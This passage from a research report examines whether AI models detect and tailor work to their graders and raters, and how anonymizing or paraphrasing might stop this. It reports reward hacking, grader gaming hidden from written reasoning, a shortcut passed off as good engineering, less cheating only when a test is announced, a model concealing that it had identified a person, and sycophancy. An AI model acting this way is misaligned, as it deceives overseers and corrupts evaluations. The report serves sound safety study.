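grader gap = rate(grader wants comprehensions, other authority wants loops) − rate(grader wants loops, other authority wants comprehensions)

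If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that sides with the other authority has a negative gap. A model that ignores both has a gap of zero, however fond it is of comprehensions, because its fondness raises both rates equally. (A gap of zero could also mean that the model gives the two authorities equal weight.)

The authorities must disagree because a model that learned only that graders like comprehensions might start using them because it assumed users like them too. It might also start using them because the documents drew its attention to them, but both copies read about comprehensions, so that effect should largely cancel out.

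Højmark and colleagues applied this method to several copies of o3 saved at different points in its capability training. On three matters of programming style, the grader gap generally grew from the early copies to the late ones. The gap stayed small when the documents contrasted two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The training had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders specifically rather than to authorities in general.

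The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. One copy of the model had learned that graders reward finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The two copies behaved similarly early in training, but by late in training each copy's honesty depended heavily on which belief it had been taught. The record-keeping test showed the same pattern.

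To check that the gap measures what it should, the researchers tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. The one based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had an average gap on comprehensions of 86 points out of a possible 100, so the planted belief almost entirely decided how it wrote its programs. The other, based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, shifted far less, which fits Redwood's impression that it had learned to reward-hack less thoroughly. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points, so an ordinary open model already leaned towards the grader.

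To check the method further, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version favoured.

The researchers planted these models' beliefs about their graders, and none of the models worked out a grader's preferences from anything an evaluator had written. The experiments therefore show what a model does with such a belief, not whether it would form one unaided. The researchers' documents do resemble real published text about how companies train and test models. Rating guidelines or a safety researcher's blog posts could conceivably have a similar, weaker effect if they ended up in the training data. The o3 copies had no safety training, so the released model may be less inclined to side with the grader.

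### Awareness that never reaches the text

Anthropic has also looked for thoughts about graders in its models' activations. It uses a decoder that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The decoder produces written descriptions of activations, and its descriptions of Claude's activations included users' gender.

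In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), Anthropic reports on tens of thousands of episodes from the model's reinforcement learning. The researchers decoded the activations at 50 random tokens in each episode into text descriptions, and a Claude model judged whether any description reflected reasoning about a grader or a scoring rubric. About 5% of the episodes showed signs of such reasoning although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Some of these episodes involved ordinary code or text for users. In 0.5% of all episodes, the awareness looked "exploitative", meaning the model seemed to adapt its work to game the grader. The 0.5% includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, and many of those cases may be harmless.

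In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), two configurations of the same model, Anthropic focused on programming tasks in training. It compared tasks it considered easy for a model to exploit, because another model graded the work, with tasks it considered safer. Grader awareness was more common in the risky group, and the exploitative kind occurred almost nowhere else. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) summarizes the card's figures for the risky group as roughly 24% of episodes with hidden grader awareness and 6% with the exploitative kind. In one episode, the model took a shortcut and presented it as normal engineering, while the decoder's description mentioned reasoning that had to look like "good engineering practice".

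Anthropic also tested whether grader awareness affected the model's answers by steering its activations away from that awareness. This changed how the model communicated. According to Digital Applied, the awareness had encouraged hedging, phrases such as "as you asked" and showy openness, but had not affected the code. Anthropic calls these tendencies superficial and sees no significant harm to the model's alignment. It found that grader awareness increased during training and was lower in settings that resemble normal use. The analysis used a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released, so the figures may not apply to the released version.

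### How far to trust the decoder

Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the 5% figure. One would be hard to obtain, because nobody knows for certain in which episodes a model really was thinking about its grader. Yet a very small error rate could produce the whole figure. Suppose that the decoder and the judging model together wrongly flag one token in 1,000, that errors are independent, and that one flagged token is enough to flag an episode. With 50 tokens per episode, the share of episodes with a false alarm would be

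1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%.

The method likely also misses some cases, because fifty tokens are a small part of a long episode and a model could think about its grader elsewhere. Anthropic gives this as a reason 5% may be too low. Other experiments give Anthropic some confidence that the decoder isn't simply making the awareness up, but it doesn't trust the method to give precise rates.

For the Fable 5 card, the researchers added a cross-check. They recorded how the activations for a phrase like "The Assistant is writing code" changed when the phrase continued with a remark about grading, and used that change as a direction for grader awareness. Episodes that the decoder had marked as grader-aware matched this direction more closely than the others did. The decoder is therefore unlikely to have simply invented the grader awareness, but the check doesn't measure how many episodes it got wrong. Both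 methods could also react to material that only resembles a graded exercise. As with probes, Anthropic cautions that finding an idea in the activations doesn't show that the model acts on it.

A flaw in training may have made written reasoning less informative in an earlier model. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, a blog series on the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports that the program assigning rewards accidentally had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. If a model's score can depend on its reasoning, training may teach it to omit thoughts about graders. Anthropic is unsure how much difference this made. The card also describes training episodes in which the model internally considered how an evaluator would score its work without writing about it.

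### Claude Fable 5.2

The most recent figures concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 treats grader awareness as a separate topic, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the new model's transcripts from automated behaviour tests scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. A score of 6 means readings of the model's internals connect the awareness to a specific choice the model made.

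The model was right to treat these as tests. The worry is that it might behave differently outside tests, and cheema objects that the card contains little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed its behaviour, or in which direction.

Anthropic tried to measure this for Opus 4.8. Researchers suppressed three directions linked to evaluation awareness in 200 test scenarios, and misbehaviour rose moderately. But suppressing unrelated directions, such as one that distinguishes a train arriving from a train leaving, also raised it somewhat, and the steering made the model's answers worse in general. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a modest effect.

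An outside test of Fable 5.2 found a larger effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, while the cheating rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the figures come from a single task. The prompt also told the model about the benchmark, so it didn't have to infer anything. Still, a model that responds this strongly to an explicit statement might also respond to subtler signs of a test.

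### Can a model tell which AI is judging it?

Many graders are language models, which are easier to recognize than most people are. In *Frontier models need only one text*, the study that had models name anonymous peer reviewers, Desai and colleagues also had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked five models to name the AI that had written each text, without a list of options.

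| Model guessing | Right company, texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models | Right company, texts by the other eight companies' models | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The top three models described the big companies' styles in similar terms. They associated GPT with hedged claims and aphorisms, Claude with quiet endings and spaces around dashes, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and clichés. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek mostly answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" regardless of the text, so much of their score in the first column is due to luck.

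Recognizing the exact version is much harder. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of the texts by three models from before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. This limits what it could learn about a judge, because two versions from the same company may have different tastes. The strongest models also attributed at least 89% of the texts by the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, possibly because those models had trained on Claude's output. (The mistake might not matter to a model trying to please its judge, if a grader that writes like Claude also grades like Claude. Nobody seems to know whether it does.)

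However, a model in training normally reads none of its grader's writing before answering. It is more likely to read AI-written text in prompts, in messages from simulated users, or in conversations with the automated investigators that companies use for testing. Such text can reveal that the supposed user is a program. On 36,427 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97% of the texts that were entirely AI-written and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. But the documents averaged 751 words, far more than a typical chat message. The AI that writes a prompt also may not be the one that scores the answer.

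Desai and colleagues tested only whether models can recognize an AI author when asked, not whether they use that recognition to suit a particular judge. The work on grader awareness doesn't show this either. The hedging and showy openness that Anthropic found may well be habits that please AI graders, but a model could learn them without knowing which AI is grading. In the closest result, Claude's answers shifted slightly when its account information named a well-known AI researcher, but the model didn't have to recognize anyone's writing.

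Researchers could adapt the method from Højmark and colleagues to test this directly. They could train a model on documents stating that Claude-based graders reward comprehensions and GPT-based graders reward loops, then have Claude and GPT each write prompts for the same programming tasks, without labeling who wrote each prompt. If the model used comprehensions more often in response to Claude's prompts, and a copy not trained on the documents did not, the trained model would have recognized the author without being asked and changed its code to suit the grader it expected.

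## How well do anonymizing and paraphrasing hide who wrote a text?

If text reveals who evaluators are, a company could change the text before it reaches the model. It could delete names, reword messages in a neutral style, or alter the details that point to a particular kind of person. Tests show that these methods remove some clues well, especially places and quirks of style. They work much less well for people whose writing a model can already recognize, and for clues that are part of the request itself.

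### One message, four treatments

Suppose the maths teacher from the first section had also given a name and a city: "hiya, dani again. my year 9s in leeds have a mock on thursday and half of them still cant do simultaneous equations. can you do me ten, answers at the bottom? no apples and oranges pls, theyre sick of it x"

The simplest method uses a program to replace names, addresses, account numbers and similar details with placeholders. The message then begins "hiya, NAME again. my year 9s in PLACE have a mock on thursday". The model can no longer infer that the author is called Dani or lives in Leeds. But "year 9s" still suggests England or Wales, the equations still suggest a maths teacher, and the style is unchanged.

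Adversarial anonymization, which Staab and colleagues developed after their work on inferring traits from Reddit comments, uses one model to guess and another to rewrite. The first model guesses the author's traits and explains which words revealed them. The second changes those words. They repeat this until the guess fails or they run out of rounds. In the first round, the guesser might cite "leeds", "year 9s" and "mock", and in the second, "hiya" and the kiss. The result could be: "Hi, my students have a test soon and half of them still can't do simultaneous equations. Could you write ten, with answers at the end? No fruit problems please, they're tired of them." This version no longer reveals the author's country, but it still clearly comes from a teacher. It also omits that the students are 13 or 14, so the model answering the request may write equations at the wrong level.

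Style rewriting changes how a message is written but keeps its facts: "My Year 9 students in Leeds have a mock examination on Thursday, and half of them are still unable to solve simultaneous equations. Please write ten problems, with the answers at the end. Please avoid apples and oranges, as the students are tired of them." This removes the greeting, the missing apostrophes and the kiss. It keeps everything the teacher mentioned, including the city, so some tools combine style rewriting with deletion.

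Differentially private rewriting replaces words at random, favouring substitutes that fit the context. With a lot of randomness, the message might become "hey, our week 5s in march hold a joke on monday and most of you never say sudden fractions." That hides the teacher quite well, but nobody could answer it. Using less randomness keeps most of the original words and most of the clues to who wrote them.

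### What differential privacy guarantees

Of the four treatments, only the last comes with a mathematical guarantee. A random procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two texts x and x′ that someone might have put in and any text y that might come out,

P(M(x) = y) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) = y)

No original can be more than e^ε times as likely as another to produce a given output. Suppose an attacker thinks Dani's message and one other are equally likely to be the original. With ε = 1, reading the output can raise the odds that it was Dani's to at most 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. With ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 to 1.

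The guarantee's main attraction is that it holds against any attacker, including future models. But it covers only the text that goes through the procedure, so it doesn't protect an email address in the account details. It also weakens with each additional message from the same person, so two messages with ε = 1 each have a combined guarantee of only ε = 2.

Many methods set ε for each word, so the total grows with the length of the message. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* tested the DP-MLM method with ε = 100 per word. For the teacher's 41 words, the total would be 4,100, which gives a limit of e^4100 to 1, far too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy. The rewritten chats were unintelligible, yet a program could still link about 40 to 50% of the people in one dataset to their earlier chats.

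*I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with blog posts by ten authors. A program that identified the authors scored 66 out of 100 on the original posts (by F1, the measure used earlier for recognizing crowd workers). It still scored 58 on posts processed with a differentially private method at ε = 100. At ε = 25, it scored 7, no better than guessing, but the method ruined the posts. Their perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text, rose from 41 to 8,770. The formal guarantee at ε = 25 still allows odds of 72 billion to 1, so the authors' protection came from the scrambling rather than the guarantee.

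### Can a model still name the author after a rewrite?

For *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts from most of their tests. They told it to make the author's style less identifiable while preserving content and meaning. Argon rewrote each text twice, and then Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon itself tried to name the authors. The table shows the share they named correctly, averaged over the two rewrites.

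| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 40.7% | 14.9% |
| Public peer reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 31.7% | 25.0% |

Rewriting removed about three fifths of Opus 5.5's correct answers on the private reviews but only a tenth on the papers. The result on reviews is the most encouraging for evaluators, because peer reviews resemble raters' critiques more than the other texts do. But all 398 private reviews came from the same six people, so it may not hold for reviewers in general.

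The figures probably also understate what the best models can do. Claude Fable 5.2 named nearly twice as many Reddit commenters as Opus 5.5 from the original comments, but it wasn't tested on the rewritten texts.

Rewriting did the least to hide writers the model already knew well. Opus 5.5 rated itself very familiar with the writer of each of 34 stories. It named the writer of 32 of these from the original text, and of 27.5 on average after rewriting. A well-known safety researcher who runs their notes through a paraphraser should therefore not count on anonymity, although short stories differ greatly from test prompts and nobody has tried this with safety researchers.

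### Why content survives rewording

A paraphraser has to keep what the author said, and people are often recognizable by what they choose to say. In the invented example from the section on recognizing individuals, four clues reduced 10,000 possible reviewers to one. Rewriting that review in neutral American English removes the British spelling but keeps the subject, the request for error bars and the citation of a little-known paper, which leaves

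10,000 / (40 × 10 × 5) = 5 candidates.

To hide the reviewer's identity further, the paraphraser would have to drop the request for error bars or the citation, which would change the review's criticisms. The same problem arises when reviewers cite their own work, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the citation.

Rewording a text leaves in place the author's particular selection of objections, examples and comparisons, which reveals more about who wrote it than the topic does. Opus 5.5 could hardly ever name a reviewer from just the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, so hiding the topic alone wouldn't help much either. Ordinary paraphrasing also leaves some of the style in place, often including sentence structure and larger patterns of phrasing, according to *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026).

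### Linking people by their chats

Peer reviews and stories are much longer than most of what raters type. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* introduced the closest match, a benchmark called PromptAnonBench. It contains real conversations from WildChat, where people asked OpenAI's models general questions, and SWE-Chat, where developers worked with coding agents. The user's messages in a conversation total a median of 45 words in WildChat and 58 in SWE-Chat.

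The benchmark models a person who has used a chatbot under their own name and then switches to a service that passes on their messages without identifying details. The chatbot company still has the old conversations and tries to work out who wrote the new ones. In the main attack, an embedding model from Google turns each conversation into 3,072 numbers, and a program attributes each new conversation to the author of the most similar old one if the two are close enough. The researchers set the threshold so that at most 10% of people with no old conversations on file would be falsely matched.

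At that threshold, the attack correctly linked at least one conversation for 50 to 75% of the developers and up to about 10% of the general users. Random matching did so for at most 5% of developers and 1% of general users. The developer result is based on only about 30 people, while the general-user result comes from tests with roughly 500 to 1,500 known users.

The researchers then applied two rewriting tools to the messages. StyleRemix shifted them towards formal prose in the active voice. A scrubber from OpenAnonymity, an anonymous chat service, replaced the names of people, places, organizations and projects and removed emoji, catchphrases and unusual capitalization. Neither tool much changed how many people the attack could link.

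The scoring partly explains this, because a person counts as re-identified if even one of their conversations is linked to them. Suppose the attack has a 20% chance of linking each conversation, and a developer has seven new ones. If the chances are independent, the attack will link at least one of them 79% of the time (1 − 0.8^7). A defence that halves the chance for each conversation only lowers this to 52%. A rater who writes hundreds of messages is exposed in the same way.

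Subject matter probably explains more, since developers tend to work on the same project for months. The researchers had removed file paths, web addresses, user names and repository names, but somebody building a chess program will keep asking about chess, in whatever style. The embeddings pick this up well because they mainly reflect meaning.

The researchers also tested their own decoy method, PromptEmbad, which adds a message to the end of a conversation to make the embedding model represent the whole chat as being about an unrelated subject, such as beekeeping. This made it harder to group anonymous conversations by author, but it still didn't protect many individuals, and an attacker who knows about the method can look for the extra message.

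The benchmark shows that 50 words of ordinary chat can contain enough information to link a person to their earlier messages, and that neutral wording doesn't remove it. None of this shows that a chatbot recognizes its raters, because the attack needs a file of old conversations with names attached, which a model answering a question doesn't have. A company that employs raters already knows who they are without the attack.

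### Why did another method do so much better?

Khan and colleagues report a far better result for rewriting. They had Llama 3.2, a small open model, read five posts by each of the ten bloggers and describe the blogger's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. They then told the model to rewrite the posts and suppress those habits. The attribution score fell from 66 to 26. They compare this with 53 for plain paraphrasing, but that figure comes from a different paraphrasing system, so their other comparisons are more informative.

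| Version of the posts | Attribution score | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66 | 1.00 |
| Plain paraphrase, earlier system | 53 | 0.79 |
| Style profile, MiniCPM3 | 49 | 0.82 |
| Plain paraphrase, Llama 3.2 | 37 | 0.75 |
| Style profile, Llama 3.2 | 26 | 0.70 |
| "Neutral style", no profile, Llama 3.2 | 24 | 0.69 |

When the same model did all the rewriting, a plain paraphrase achieved about three quarters of the improvement. Asking for a neutral style hid the bloggers' identities slightly better than the profile did, though the profile preserved somewhat more of the rare, informative words. The choice of model mattered more than the profile, since MiniCPM3, another small model, left the score at 49 with the same method. Scores also fall roughly as the rewrites become less similar to the original, so some of the protection may come from lost content. Khan and colleagues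 acknowledge that attribution scores can't distinguish hidden style from lost content.

The attacker was also easier to evade than the one in PromptAnonBench. It was a classifier trained only on the bloggers' original posts, and such classifiers do badly on any unfamiliar kind of text, as the tests on new platforms showed. On a second dataset, of Google reviews by nine people, rewriting cut the score from 77 to 21. When Khan and colleagues retrained the attacker on rewritten reviews, the score rose to 35. A model that trains on rewritten messages from the same raters would resemble the retrained attacker.

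The texts also differ in how much their topics vary. A blogger may write about an article one day and the blog's design the next, so the classifier has to rely more on style, which rewriting can change. A developer's requests concern the same project week after week, so their topic could help identify the developer even after rewriting.

The number of possible authors has a less obvious effect. Zhang and Zhang tested the same defences on news articles in two ways. In the first, a program based on GPT-4.1 had to decide whether a particular journalist wrote an article. A plain paraphrase lowered its F1 score only from 0.83 to 0.76, where guessing would score about 0.5. In the second, the program had to find the author among a large number of journalists, and the same kind of paraphrase reduced its top-3 accuracy from 15.6% to 3.5%. With few candidates, the clues that survive a paraphrase are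 usually enough to identify the author. By that logic, Khan and colleagues' ten bloggers should have been easy to tell apart even after rewriting, but they weren't. This suggests that the attacker and the kind of text account for most of the difference from PromptAnonBench.

Zhang and Zhang got better results by giving the rewriter the attacker's own explanations, much as adversarial anonymization does. For example, if the attacker had identified a journalist by long sentences and legal jargon, the rewriter would get instructions to change those. This lowered the two scores to 0.56 and 1.2%. But the same attacker both guided the rewriting and tested the result, so a different attacker might detect clues that this one missed.

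### Hiding traits instead of names

No model could name most raters anyway, so it matters more whether anonymizing hides their traits. Developers have usually tested anonymizing tools by counting how many names and numbers the tools catch. *RAT-Bench* (2026) instead measures what a language model can still infer from the cleaned text, which is the right test for raters.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested adversarial anonymization and their own refinement of it, TRACE, in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*. TRACE also gives the rewriter a list of the words that received the most attention inside a language model just before it guessed the trait. On invented comments, GPT-4o inferred 71% of traits correctly from the original text, 26% after adversarial anonymization and 27% after TRACE. An earlier test found 56% accuracy after a standard Microsoft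 tool masked names and places. On the SynthPAI test set, accuracy was 34% after TRACE and 42% after adversarial anonymization.

Some traits were much easier to hide than others. These are the results for TRACE with a version of Llama 2 doing the guessing:

| Trait | Correct, original text | Correct, after TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 84% | 15% |
| Gender | 79% | 53% |
| Location | 74% | 7% |
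| Relationship status | 57% | 29% |
| Income | 51% | 41% |
| Occupation | 51% | 17% |
| Age | 36% | 24% |
| Education | 16% | 15% |

Guesses about location often depend on one or two phrases, like the "hook turn" that revealed Melbourne, and a rewriter can replace them without changing much else. With two options for gender, a coin toss gets 50% right, so there was almost nothing left to hide, even though accuracy looks hard to reduce. Income also has only a few categories, so lucky guesses are common. For education, the model's accuracy had little room to fall. The models making these guesses were old and fairly weak by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one would probably recover more.

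Yan and colleagues also present a method called RPS, which reduced nearly all these figures to zero. It adds a string of characters to the text that makes a model begin its reply with a refusal when asked to profile the author. This may help against strangers who collect posts and profile people in bulk, but it wouldn't help a rater, because the string stops the model from reporting a guess, and a chatbot can tailor its answers without reporting one. To find the string, the defender also needs access to the model's next-word probabilities.

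People who write with an AI assistant already change their style somewhat without meaning to. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) links the spread of language models to less varied writing. If raters' messages come to sound more alike, guesses based on spelling or tone should become less reliable, but guesses based on what raters ask about wouldn't be affected.

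### When the attacker can search the web

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) is the largest test of defences against models that can look things up. Wen and Li started with 822 people who had identified themselves on a Reddit forum for question-and-answer sessions. They had a language model write an interview with each person about using AI at work, based on facts from the person's own web pages, and removed direct identifiers. Models then had up to ten web searches to identify each interviewee, and the best model identified nearly half.

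Wen and Li tried three defences on interviews that the models could identify:

- **Masking.** They replaced the names of people, places and organizations. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews.
- **False details.** They replaced telling facts with plausible untrue ones. This halved average accuracy, but some models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors and found the person anyway.
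- **Privacy instructions.** They told the models to protect the interviewee's privacy. Accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the replies that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search.

The third result matters most for raters because it shows that a model may not disclose what it has inferred. If an overseer asked one of these models whether it had identified them, the model could refuse to answer even if it had just looked them up. Instructions are also easy to get around. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li linked six of 24 real interviews with scientists to specific publications by splitting the search into harmless-looking steps.

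The 85.3% figure comes from a harsh measure, though. It counts an interview as identified if any of several models succeeds, and it leaves out interviews that were already safe. The invented interviews also drew on facts from web pages, so there was always something to find. When Wen and Li searched for the people behind 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%.

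### What the protection costs

Researchers measure lost meaning in different ways, so the scores below allow only a rough comparison.

| Method | Effect on inference | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial anonymization | Traits inferred by GPT-4o fall from 71% to between 26% and 39%, depending on the rewriter | About 90 out of 100 |
| OpenAnonymity's scrubber | Little change in linked chat users | 4.8 out of 5 |
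| StyleRemix | Little change in linked chat users | 4.5 out of 5 for coding chats, 4.2 for general ones |
| Style profile, Llama 3.2 | Attribution score for ten bloggers falls from 66 to 26 | Similarity of 0.70 |
| DP-MLM, ε = 100 per word | About 40 to 50% of coding users still linked | 1.6 out of 5 |
| False details | Accuracy of naming interviewees halves | Some facts are now wrong |

Language models assigned the scores out of 5 and out of 100, and the averages don't show the worst cases. StyleRemix averaged 4.2 out of 5 for general chats, but 13% of those conversations scored 1 or 2, which means that a core request had disappeared or turned into a different one. Similarity scores can stay high even when a rewrite drops a single name or number that the answer depends on. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) checks rewrites of 53 real interviews more strictly, by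 comparing each one with a list of facts from the original. The accuracy figures from the test with Argon's rewrites can't show whether Argon followed its instruction to preserve the meaning.

A general score also doesn't show which details a particular request needs. Deleting "leeds" from the teacher's message does the request no harm, because simultaneous equations are the same everywhere. Deleting "year 9s" removes the best clue to the teacher's country, but also the only indication of how hard the questions should be. A careful rewriter could write "13-year-olds" instead, which hides the country and keeps the level. The message would still reveal that the author probably teaches, and no rewrite could hide that without making the request less clear.

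## Would hiding the rater stop the tailoring?

Anonymizing and paraphrasing remove only some of the clues to who wrote a message. That may be enough to stop the tailoring, because a model gains from following a clue only if the clue is reliable enough. In the earlier example, where 70% of raters wanted correction and 30% wanted agreement, the clue's likelihood ratio had to be above 2.33. A doubtful or insistent tone that was right 80% of the time had a ratio of 4. Suppose a paraphraser flattens the tone until it is right only 60% of the time. The ratio falls to 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so the model does best by correcting everybody, even though the tone still carries some information about the rater.

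### Counting clues over a whole conversation

A conversation usually contains more than one cue, and the likelihood ratios of independent cues multiply. If three such cues each have a ratio of 1.5 in favor of agreement, they combine to 1.5³ ≈ 3.4, and agreeing again raises the model's expected score. Two cues give 2.25, which isn't quite enough. The table gives the best average score a model could get from these raters.

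| Cues in the conversation | Best average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.700 |
| One, right 60% of the time | 0.700 |
| Three, each right 60% of the time | 0.720 |
| Nine, each right 60% of the time | 0.775 |
| One, right 80% of the time | 0.800 |

With nine weak cues, the model agrees when at least six of them suggest that the rater prefers agreement, and it gains three quarters as much as it did from the original strong cue. Real cues overlap, so the gain would grow more slowly with each added cue. Partial concealment can therefore help, but a company that tests its paraphraser on single messages will overestimate the protection. A better test would measure how well a program can guess raters' preferences from entire paraphrased conversations.

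*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) gives another reason to look at the whole conversation. Some users noticed differences between political explanations that a model wrote with and without their earlier messages in its context, even when the model couldn't accurately summarize their politics.

The arithmetic above covers only what a model learns from ratings. Hiding the raters would not change any sycophancy the model learns at other stages of training.

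### Taking the opinion out of the prompt

The nearest evidence on behaviour comes from experiments that change a prompt before the model answers it. In an early example, *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) had Llama 2 rewrite each prompt without the user's opinion and then answer from the rewritten version alone. In one prompt, the user asks which American actor plays in the band Dogstar and adds that it might be Johnny Depp. Given the original prompt, Llama 2 congratulates the user on being right. When the rewrite drops the guess, the model correctly answers Keanu Reeves.

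Across 200 quiz prompts, the rewriting raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%. Accuracy was 82.0% when the prompts had never contained an opinion, so the rewriting recovered about nine tenths of the loss. Paraphrasing helped much less when the model could also see the original prompt, with accuracy reaching only 74.5%.

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested a milder change, which was to ask a question instead of stating a view. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions and turned each into statements of varying confidence, such as "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered, and two models scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Answers to questions scored 24 percentage points lower than answers to statements with the same content.

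The researchers then compared four remedies. Their estimates are on a log-odds scale, so lowering an estimate by d divides the odds of scoring above any given level by e^d.

| Remedy | Estimate without it | Estimate with it | Odds of a higher score divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model turns the statement into a question | 1.13 | −0.55 | 5.4 |
| The answering model does so itself | 1.13 | 0.16 | 2.6 |
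| An instruction not to be sycophantic | 1.13 | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| "I believe" becomes "the user believes" | 1.42 | 1.19 | 1.3 |

The separate rewriter probably did best because the answering model never saw the original statement. But the median sycophancy score was only 1 out of 15, so there was little to remove. Since the questions had no clear answers, the study can't show whether the models became more accurate.

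Putting an opinion in the third person helped little in that study but helped more in *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Seven models with about 7 billion parameters each showed 13.6% more sycophancy on average when a wrong opinion began with "I believe" than when it began with "they believe". These models were small and already dated.

Somebody else's opinion can still mislead a model. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 open models. Attributing a wrong answer to an unnamed expert cut accuracy by 16 percentage points. The wording "we think" did the most harm, cutting accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. A paraphraser that keeps the opinion and changes only the pronoun therefore does little to prevent the problem.

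In one of their comparisons, some prompts ended with "I will be evaluating your response" and others with a line about always trusting AI. Accuracy differed by at most two points. The models were already following the user's opinion, and announcing an evaluation hardly changed how often they did so. But the answers were only a word or a phrase long, so tailoring such as a softened verdict or an omitted warning could not appear in them.

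Rewording a question may reduce tailoring for reasons other than hiding the rater. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) studied language models that stand in for survey respondents, and found that third-person questions led them to give fewer of the answers people give to look good. The study offers three explanations, but its data can't separate them. The rewording may have made the questions seem less like an evaluation, given the models less reason to agree with the user, or switched them from playing a person to predicting what people would answer.

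### Hiding the person behind the opinion

Nearly all of these experiments remove an opinion that the user has stated, but a paraphraser meant to protect raters would have to remove hints from which a model could infer their age, politics or wish for approval. One of Weston and Sukhbaatar's tests was closer to this case because it removed a fact about the user rather than an opinion. Llama 2 commented on an argument more favourably when the user added "I wrote this argument", and removing that line made the comments more neutral.

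Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, kept the user's claim the same and varied the information the model had about the user. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented people, most containing claims that needed some correction or qualification, and tested 14 models on them. A one-paragraph profile of the person, placed directly before the message, increased inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

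So leaving out the profile would have prevented about seven bad answers in every hundred. But a profile states traits outright, while raters' messages usually only hint at them. A long conversation in character, without a profile, is a better comparison. It increased inappropriate agreement by only 1.7 to 2.6 points, and there was an increase even when the conversation belonged to a different invented person. Some of the effect therefore seems to come from personal talk in general, and hiding who the user is wouldn't remove that part.

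### Teaching a model to ignore the cue

Consistency training changes the model without altering the user's message. Researchers record the model's answer to a clean question, add an irrelevant cue to the question, and train the model to give the same answer. A second version trains the model's activations, rather than its words, to match those from the clean question.

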